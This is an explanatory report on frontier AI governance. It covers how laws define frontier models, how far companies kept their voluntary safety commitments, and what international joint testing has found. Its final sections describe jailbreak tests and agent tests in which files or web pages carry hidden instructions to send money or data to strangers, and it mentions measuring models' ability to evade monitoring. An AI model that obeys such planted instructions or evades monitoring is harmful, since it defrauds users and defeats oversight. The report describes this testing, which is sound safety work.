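Frontier developers already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. One example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is a model that could help people with basic technical training create and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test this for a biological attack, testers might have novices work through a simulation of the key steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often they succeed.

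Human trials of this kind are slow and expensive compared with counting operations. They also come late. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Companies also have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under the law. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role that such rules give them.

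Users can also make a model more capable after its release, the UK government noted in its 2023 discussion paper, by using better prompts, extra software tools or teams of cooperating models, none of which takes much computing power. A model that was below a capability threshold at release could therefore exceed it later without being retrained.

Standard benchmarks are cheaper, but they stop separating the best models from the rest as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 by 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so it is practically impossible to score much above 93% honestly, and companies have stopped reporting their results. A legal threshold of 85% would have identified frontier models in 2023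 but been useless by 2025.

Researchers get round this by merging many benchmarks into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a statistical method from the design of exams, as the guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. In its basic form, the method gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, choosing the values that best reproduce the real results:

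expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. As models approach the maximum score on old benchmarks, researchers can add harder ones to the same scale, and they don't have to test every model on every benchmark.

Kaplan wants developers to track an index of this kind. The proposal was a reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested in November that companies set common limits using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Loss is available earlier than benchmark scores and doesn't hit a ceiling in the same way, but it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. In the figures that 机器之心 reproduces, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a better (lower) loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902. On Anthropic's in-house version of the capabilities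 index, however, GPT-4.5 scores 137 and o3 scores 149, so a limit on loss would have caught the weaker model first.

Loss is also easy to game. A developer can adjust the end of pretraining to raise the measured loss without making the final product worse, so customers won't care. To report a lower score on a capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, which auditors are more likely to notice.

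Kaplan would therefore keep loss as an early warning and also measure the model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measurements describe what people fear better than any count of operations does, but they are much harder to write into law because someone has to choose the tests and make sure they stay reliable.

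Even a model's index score depends on who calculates it. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave GPT-6 Astra the top score, 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's version gives Fable 5.1 a score of 174.6. A rule that started at 170 would therefore cover Fable 5.1 if the regulator used Anthropic's index, but not if it used Epoch's. Anthropic also tested Claude models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public one, so its comparison between companies isn't quite like for like.

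### Covering the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the definition on the developer. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, includes sample wording that covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and accept that lawmakers might prefer another.

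Their argument starts from how American law treats drugs and banks. Regulators approve each drug because it doesn't change once it has left the factory. A safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it fails, so much of the regulation applies to the bank itself. They argue that frontier AI is more like banking, because developers change their models constantly and can create serious danger without any new model, for instance by letting a rival state steal an important algorithm or failing to vet staff who could sabotage safety systems.

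Company-wide rules also cover small models that fall below a compute threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Developers can run dozens or hundreds of such models in parallel on one task, and a threshold applied to each model separately would miss the whole group.

A test based on spending is fairly easy to apply, because accountants know how to measure spending and the list of big spenders changes more slowly than the list of top models. It also leaves out start-ups. But it would include a company that spends billions on research before it sells anything, which the revenue tests in California and New York would leave out of the large-developer category.

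A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting itself into several firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle this, since banking and labour law already have ways to treat linked firms as one. An attempt would also be hard to hide because there are so few frontier developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are less confident about dangerous models from companies that don't spend enough to qualify. They say they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier, beyond heavy investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. California's legislature had the same worry, and acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need new legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025, ETO's text). A test based on company spending can help a government see a dangerous ability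 early, but it does little about the cheaper copies that follow. This gap is serious because open-weight models are only months behind on hacking.

The two kinds of test work better together. SB 27, a California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model above 10^25 operations, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues advised a sponsor of the bill and support it. The spending test largely answers Sacks's objection, because a start-up that trains one $14 million model would not be covered. The low compute threshold makes it hard for a rich developer to avoid coverage by training efficiently.

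Newer proposals would measure more of what happens inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes ways to track how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. The measurements don't have thresholds yet, and outsiders could rely on them only if independent evaluators had access to the company's systems. Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators that access.

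### Ranking against the best

A relative definition like the British one never needs a new numerical threshold, but somebody has to test all the leading models on the same tasks after every important release.

Which systems count as frontier also depends on the tasks used to compare them. Epoch AI found in September that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics but not in software engineering. The best model also may not be public. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, while Fable 5.2, its best released model, scored 179.4. If the comparison includes internal models, "match or exceed", read literally, would exclude every Claude model that anyone can buy. Leaving internal models out, however, would mean the definition doesn't cover the most capable systems.

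If a rule defines frontier systems by rank, a developer cannot know in advance whether it will be covered, because that depends on what its competitors release in the meantime. Rank is more useful for revising tests based on compute or spending. A regulator could check once a year which models were within, say, six months of the leader, and then move the threshold to cover them.

### Why countries need definitions that fit together

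If the developer of the model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations did very little training after that, the EU AI Act would cover the model but California's law would not. European officials would then have a right to safety information about a model built in California, while California's own officials would not. If the two governments wanted to test the model together, California would depend on the company's goodwill because only the EU could rely on the law.

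Shared duties have the same weakness. If two countries promise to warn each other about serious incidents with frontier models, and one hears nothing, it can't tell whether there was no incident or whether the other country's definition of "frontier" excluded the model involved.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that two American states with the same compute threshold could still disagree about whether a model is covered if one counted generated training data and the other did not. New York and Illinois have modelled their laws on California's, which helps. But *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), another Carnegie report, lists which companies to cover among the design choices California faces in putting its law into practice.

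US rules are harder for other governments to match because the US hasn't published its test for which models are covered. In July the federal government was close to finishing a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release, but Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, found it still unclear what counted as an advanced model. In August the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria".

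Governments were closer to a common unit for defining frontier systems in 2024, when Belfield could point to compute thresholds in an American executive order, the EU AI Act and a draft Chinese law. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025. For the longer term, Belfield suggested an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to harmonise and monitor national rules.

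Governments could begin by keeping their own thresholds, as long as they counted compute in the same way and told one another which models and companies they had classed as frontier. A tester in London would then know which results to ask officials in Brussels or Sacramento for.

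## What have AI companies promised, and have they kept their promises?

Frontier developers have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, publish their safety policies and stop development as a last resort. The big American companies have mostly published policies and run tests. They have been much more reluctant to commit to stopping, and in February 2026 Anthropic, which wrote the first policy of this kind in 2023, dropped its pledge to pause.

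### How a safety commitment works

Most safety frameworks rest on if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, formulated the idea this way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the approach is attractive because people don't have to agree on how soon catastrophic risks will arrive. A company can also make these commitments early, before it has a finished model and a launch date to protect.

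SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, borrows its standard for a complete commitment from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out that standard. Under it, a company first states the most harm it will accept and how likely that harm may be. It then picks a measurable sign of danger and a measurable requirement for its safeguards. If it can't meet the requirement, it pauses development or release until it can.

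Here is an example with invented numbers. A company will accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance a year that its model helps to cause 1,000 deaths. It calculates that ordinary precautions will keep the risk within this limit unless the model can guide more than a fifth of novices through a laboratory exercise. Above that level, the company will release the model only if its safeguards block at least 99.9% of harmful requests in trials.

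The companies' actual frameworks are much vaguer. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many of their thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". No company published probability or severity scores for the scenarios it was worried about.

### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, hacking and AI self-improvement. In the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed, a worrying test result goes through five steps:

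1. OpenAI runs evaluations to find out whether the model has reached a threshold, and puts the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. It describes the safeguards it plans to use in a Safeguards Report.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the evidence, judges how much risk would remain with the safeguards in place, and recommends what to do.
4. OpenAI's leadership decides.
5. A safety committee of the board can demand reports and, where necessary, reverse the decision.

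The leadership can also decide without the advisory group. So an outsider who learned of a bad test result could tell who would handle it, but not what they would do. Other companies' frameworks have the same imbalance. Ten of the twelve scored 50% or more for explaining how the company makes go or no-go decisions, but none came near 50% for defining how much risk is too much.

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the danger thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it applied the safeguards for that threshold as a precaution. These made the model's weights harder to steal and the model harder to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring its restrictions. The commitment worked in this case, because an ambiguous result led to more protection before anyone had proved the model dangerous. But Anthropic was able to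 add the safeguards and still launch, so we can't tell from this case whether it would have stopped the launch if it had been unable to add them.

### The main rounds of promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple the following July. They promised to:

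- have insiders and outsiders attack their models to look for dangers;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased weights;
- reward people who report flaws;
- mark AI-generated content;
- report what their models can and can't do;
- study risks to society;
- use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises were to last until regulations covered the same issues. The July text applied to models more powerful than any then available, but the September text applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. The second version made more sense for companies such as Cohere and IBM, which could otherwise have signed without ever building a model that the promises covered.

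The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from the Seoul summit of May 2024, went further. According to Zhang and colleagues, twenty companies signed eight commitments. Each company promised to assess its frontier models before deployment, set thresholds for intolerable risk, say what it would do if a model crossed one, and publish all this in a safety framework. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. Three signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, are Chinese.

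In China, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, also signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. They agreed to assess models before releasing them and to keep testing them afterwards. The update added a promise to examine misuse in "frontier fields" more closely.

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and ensures that they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an outside auditor or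 evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The two-page accord had no dates. In early December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies accepted the following deadlines, which come from a White House statement reproduced by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

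| Promised step | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of models | December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | December 2026 |
| Make public a timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Apply minimum in-house standards to those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | January 2027 |

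Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse reports that it is not known what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

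The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are the loosest of these promises. They came from a meeting of AI leaders that King Charles convened in Scotland that September. The ten principles call for AI that serves people and the environment, for "prudence at the frontier", and for human accountability, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The foundation, which led the drafting, says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

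It isn't clear who has signed them. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI as signatories, while the Ditchley Foundation says that participants from those companies contributed to the text. The difference hardly matters in practice, because nobody could show that a company had broken a promise to be prudent.

### How many companies kept their promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the 2023 pledges. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the White House's own wording, and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point on a question if it had published enough evidence of doing what the question described. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

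Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. The researchers asked three questions about this for each of 16 companies, so that average means they found good evidence in about eight of 48 cases. Eleven companies scored zero.

A zero means that outsiders could not confirm that a company kept the promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. Apart from the promise to report publicly on their models, the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to reveal how they guard their secrets. Some of the eleven, such as the data-labelling firm Scale AI, also did not mainly train models. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because nobody set up a way to monitor them or report progress to the public.

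The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check. Zhang and colleagues report that twelve of the twenty signatories had published one by December 2025 and that eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had not. Stelling and colleagues also count twelve. They name six companies that had not published one: the three Chinese signatories, Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. They do not name the other two.

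Zhipu AI, which now trades as Z.ai, developed GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that produced working attacks on Firefox. The company is one of the most capable open-weight developers. It signed a promise at Seoul to set danger thresholds but, by these counts, never published any. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't sign at Seoul.

Stelling and colleagues also graded the contents of the twelve published frameworks. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups, covering how companies identify risks, analyse them, treat them and govern their own decisions. They marked each framework on every criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. A firm promise ("we will") earned more than a vague one ("we may consider"). One researcher marked the first three groups and a second marked governance, then two others reviewed all the marks for consistency.

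| | White House commitments | Seoul frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues |
| Companies scored | 16 | 12 |
| Evidence | Companies' public documents to the end of 2024 | The published frameworks only |
| Scoring | 30 yes-or-no questions | 65 weighted criteria, marked from 0 to 100% |
| Typical score | 53% (average) | 18% (median) |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% |
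| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% |

The first study measures whether a company has shown that it did certain things, while the second compares its written policy with an ideal that no AI company has yet met. The gap between 53% and 18% therefore doesn't mean that companies got worse. Counting the eight missing frameworks as zeros would bring the median for all twenty signatories down to 10.5%.

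Even so, the companies could do much better by adopting each other's promises. A framework that copied the best passage from any company on each criterion would score 54%. This is strong evidence against the excuse that better promises are technically impossible, because at least one company has already made each of them.

There are two reasons to treat the ranking cautiously. First, the researchers read companies' policies but did not observe what the companies do, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. Second, SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this connection.

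The scores also explain why the White House Accord concentrates on audits and boards. At the time of the study, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether staff had followed procedure. Of the accord's six signatories, only OpenAI scored above 25% on having a board committee that oversees risk. If auditors now test whether the controls work, as the accord requires, that will improve on most of these frameworks.

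### Frameworks that companies have changed

In its original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate. The company removed that commitment in its February 2026 revision, citing collective action problems, according to Zhang and colleagues. The problem is that a company that stops alone puts itself at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on, and the world may be no safer. The policy director of METR, the non-profit that had helped develop Anthropic's first policy, called the change further evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. The policy director also feared that, without sharp thresholds, danger could build up gradually with no single moment when anyone has to act.

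Anthropic's reason is serious, but it was just as true in 2023, when the company made the promise. The models were further from the thresholds then, and a pledge to pause is easy to make while a pause is unlikely.

xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. This didn't break a formal promise, because the thresholds were only in a draft, but dropping them after Grok 4 had exceeded them looks bad. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card (the document in which developers normally report test results), although it had committed to sharing such results.

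Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They recommend that companies log each change and the reason for it, so that outsiders can tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Revising a framework can be justified, since a threshold written in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing.

Companies have also strengthened some safeguards and commitments. Anthropic added safeguards for Claude Opus 4 that it hadn't applied to earlier models, and the accord's signatories have agreed to audits that many of them hadn't promised before. In this small sample, companies have been willing to add safeguards that let a launch go ahead, but not to stay bound by a rule that could prevent one.

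### Why rivals might wait together but not alone

The collective action problem is easiest to see in an example with two developers and invented scores. Each developer can wait until its safeguards are ready or continue immediately.

| | B waits | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one point more by continuing than by waiting, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited. If A keeps a promise to wait regardless of what others do, and B continues, A gets nothing.

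A conditional promise changes the result. If A waits only as long as B waits, B has to choose between 3 and 1, so B waits too. This works only if A can see what B is doing and no third company is ready to take the lead. But there are several companies in at least two countries, so few people expect private promises to solve the problem on their own.

Under their safety frameworks, several companies measure a model's risk against what competitors have released. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. If one company releases a dangerous model, another can argue that its own model adds little danger.

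Rival AI companies cooperate mainly through the Frontier Model Forum. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They pay for independent safety research through a shared fund and agreed in March 2025 to exchange safety information, though they have published very little about how the exchange works. These six companies also scored highest on the White House commitments. However, they are among the richest developers and most of them signed early, so their scores don't prove that membership improves behaviour.

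Felstead would like companies to work together more directly. They could test one another's models, report accidents and near misses to one another, lend computing power for safety work, or agree to pause when a model crosses a threshold.

Competition law is an obstacle to some of this cooperation, because it exists to stop rivals from making deals that hurt customers. Felstead identifies four concerns under American law: agreements to restrict output, fix prices, divide up a market, and share commercially sensitive information. A shared test for biological danger probably raises few of them. An agreement to delay the next generation of models is much closer to a restriction on output, since customers would get less than competition would have given them. Such an agreement therefore carries the greatest legal risk, though it would also do the most to address the race.

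Uncertainty about what the law allows may be enough on its own to discourage companies from cooperating on safety. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission once recognised in joint guidelines that cooperation between competitors can benefit consumers, but they abandoned those guidelines in 2024. That year, Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what safety cooperation is legal. Felstead proposes new guidance or a "safe harbour", a legal promise not to punish certain kinds of cooperation, modelled on existing rules for joint research and information sharing.

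The exemption would have to be narrow, because companies allowed to discuss when to release their models could also use those discussions to protect their profits or keep newcomers out. The White House Accord makes the legal question more immediate, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Meeting at the government's invitation probably makes prosecution less likely, but a voluntary accord can't change the law.

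### How promises became legal duties

Lawmakers have copied the frameworks more readily than companies have strengthened them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Signing is optional, but developers that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply with the Act.

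The code requires developers to have a safety and security framework before they put a model on the market. They must define levels of risk by what a model can measurably do, and at least one level must exceed what current models can do. They must also estimate when their models might pass the highest level, so that the authorities can prepare. These requirements go well beyond most of the voluntary frameworks, which rarely contain anything so measurable.

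Under California's SB 53, large frontier developers must also follow the frameworks they publish. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the law's revenue threshold. New York's nearly identical RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat offences, and Illinois has a similar law.

All this supports Karnofsky's argument that voluntary frameworks could serve as prototypes for regulation. In the two years between Anthropic's first policy and the signing of SB 53, companies worked out much of what the law now requires them to write down.

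A weakness of the American laws is that they enforce whatever a company has written, which gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks. A company that breaks a commitment like "we will pause if the model passes this test" risks a fine, but it is almost impossible to catch a company violating "we may consider pausing." Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. In a possible early sign of companies becoming vaguer, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, and Stelling and colleagues chose to assess the company's older, voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. This one example doesn't establish a motive. The European approach reduces the problem because the authorities say what a framework must contain.

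### Are voluntary promises worth having?

Supporters of voluntary measures have a reasonable case. These measures let companies try different methods, and Wang and colleagues add that such measures can align practices across countries with very different legal systems. The Seoul commitments put American and Chinese developers on one list in May 2024, which no law could have done. Companies also know details about their models that legislators don't. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes the White House Accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but notes that other questions remain unanswered.

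Critics reply that promises fail when they become expensive to keep. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the harm. A public pledge can also do damage by making people believe a company has acted when it has changed nothing.

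The critics have mostly been right about the promises that matter most. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, xAI dropped its thresholds, and the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments published no frameworks. A survey by the social enterprise Concordia AI, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. The international reach of voluntary measures has so far consisted mainly of signatures.

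Voluntary promises still have some value. Without them, California would have had no frameworks to make enforceable, and companies have kept many of the easier commitments. Promises work best when outsiders can tell whether a company has kept them. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and come with public evidence, such as a progress report after six months.

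The accord's new deadlines are a partial improvement by that standard. On 1 January 2027 anyone will be able to ask six companies for the name of their auditor, but it will be harder to learn what the auditors find. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether they had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, and all twelve scored zero.

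## What does joint testing of frontier models involve, and what has it found?

In joint testing, two or more institutes or companies plan and run an evaluation together, or run it in parallel on the same model. It gives governments evidence that doesn't come from the developer alone. A result that testers in several countries reach separately is also harder to dismiss than one from a single government.

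Much of the public work on joint testing comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network), which links testing bodies in nine countries and the European Union. Its members have run three joint exercises, mainly to learn how to test a model together rather than to inspect the models. A few governments have also tested models before release, under separate arrangements with the companies.

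### From a question to a score

Institutes that jointly test a new model's hacking ability first have to agree on what counts as hacking ability, and their choice of tasks can determine the result. In AISI's tests, for example, Mythos Preview did much better on short puzzles than on a simulated attack on a company network. NAAIMES's first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises testers to define the ability before they pick any tasks and to state what their definition leaves out.

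Next, the institutes need access. They can download an open-weight model, but for a closed one they depend on the developer, which may offer the ordinary public service or a version with the safeguards switched off. With safeguards on, a model that refuses to write an attack can get the same score as one that doesn't know how. Some hosting companies also run models at lower numerical precision or accept shorter inputs, so one institute may unknowingly test a weaker copy than another. To check for this, NAAIMES recommends trying a few questions first and comparing the scores with published ones.

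The institutes then need to choose the prompts, tools and settings. Temperature, for instance, controls how random the model's choice of words is, and a token limit determines how long it can work. The institutes also need a scoring rule. A computer can check the answer to a sum, but people or a second AI model, called a judge model, must decide whether open-ended answers are acceptable.

The Network wants every institute to score in the same way, but it is less strict about prompts. Although identical prompts make models easier to compare, a prompt that suits one model can keep another from performing at its best. Institutes that want to know the most a model can do should adapt the prompt to that model, a process called elicitation.

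During elicitation, testers who keep adjusting a prompt on the questions they will report can end up with a prompt that works only on those questions. The Network's guide therefore suggests splitting a benchmark into separate parts: two to five items for first experiments and, as a rule of thumb, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 40 tasks, that leaves only 8 to 12 for the final score, which makes it less precise.

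Each institute runs every task several times, keeps full logs of what the model did, and reports the model's score with a margin of error. If the scores differ, the institutes should be able to find the reason in the logs and code.

### Is a disagreement real?

Say one institute records 60 successes in 100 runs and another records 48 in 100. Before anyone hunts for a fault, they should check whether chance could have produced the gap. For success rates p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, the standard error of the difference is:

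SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Here the standard error of the gap is √(0.0024 + 0.0025) = 0.07, or 7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the 12-point gap, from roughly −2 to 26 points. It includes zero, so the two institutes may not disagree at all. If each had done 400 runs with the same success rates, the standard error would be 3.5 points and the interval would run from about 5 to 19 points, which would make chance a poor explanation for the gap.

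The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks also make 100 runs, but attempts at the same task tend to end the same way, so they reveal less about how the model would do on new tasks.

A smaller gap between scores can be stronger evidence of a problem if the margin of error is small. In the Network's first exercise, the American and Singaporean scores on a maths test differed by 6.5 points, while the American margin of error was half a point. The difference came from a problem in the code.

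### The Network and its members

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which produces the strongest open-weight models, is not a member.

The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the name and Britain became coordinator. The new name fits the work, which has always been more about measurement than about deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

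In February 2026 the members published a list of agreed practices and open questions, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. They met again in Seoul in July and completed the guide to automated evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the meeting and names AI agents as a priority for further guidance.

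By then the Network had run three exercises, the last of them in two strands:

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore, with eight other members helping | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests and jailbreaks in ten languages |
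| Agents: fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Singapore, with other members helping | Two unnamed models, one closed and one open-weight | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
| Agents: hacking, July 2025 | UK, EU and Australia | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking puzzles |

The United States took part in the pilot but does not appear among the participants in the later exercises, although the hacking strand used American test code. Its absence is significant because most frontier developers are based there.

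### One model, three scores

The pilot used an open-weight model from Meta and two benchmarks that were probably too easy for it. This hardly mattered, since the institutes were testing their own evaluation methods. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the model first scored 89.9% on the maths problems in Singapore's tests, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. The American and Singaporean results differed even though both teams had put the same eight worked examples in their prompts.

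The three teams then shared their code and logs. They found that they had extracted the final answer from the model's output in different ways and set different limits on output length. Once they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

On the reading test, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team had the model reason step by step, spent extra time improving the instructions, and got 82.7. If a law had set a danger threshold of 80 on this test, the same model would have crossed it in the American team's test but not in the other two. A threshold agreed between countries is therefore of little use unless they also agree on how to run the test.

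### Do safeguards work in other languages?

Developers train and check many safeguards mainly in English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Network's members translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether safeguards also worked in other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. People who knew each language marked the models' answers as acceptable or not, and a judge model marked them separately.

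One of the two models tested gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average, and the other 73.7%. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, though results in every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, with only about half the answers acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. The testers were surprised that the models did worse on privacy in English than in several other languages.

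The more useful finding was that the judge model disagreed with the human markers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. They disagreed most often when the tested model opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. For example, when a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair, the model explained what the test needs and suggested getting legal advice. The judge model accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human marker rejected it.

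Translation can also make a test question invalid. One prompt concerned copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but a Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The request would be an offence in another country but was harmless in Canada, so it was not wrong for a model to help with it there.

The scores come from one run per language, and most languages had few markers. They show that English results don't guarantee safety in other languages, but they aren't precise enough to rank languages a few points apart.

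### What happened when the Network tested agents?

An agent can do harm as well as describe it. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report how the Network gave agents simulated tools, such as email and banking functions, and three kinds of task involving fraud or leaks of private data:

- a user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport;
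- a user makes a harmless request, but a file or web page contains a hidden instruction to send money or data to a stranger;
- a user makes a harmless request that a careless agent could handle badly, such as posting a list of tweets when one contains a password.

The larger, closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, with a range of 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller, open-weight model averaged 23%. Both did much worse than the chat models did in the language exercise, though the models and tasks were too different for an exact comparison.

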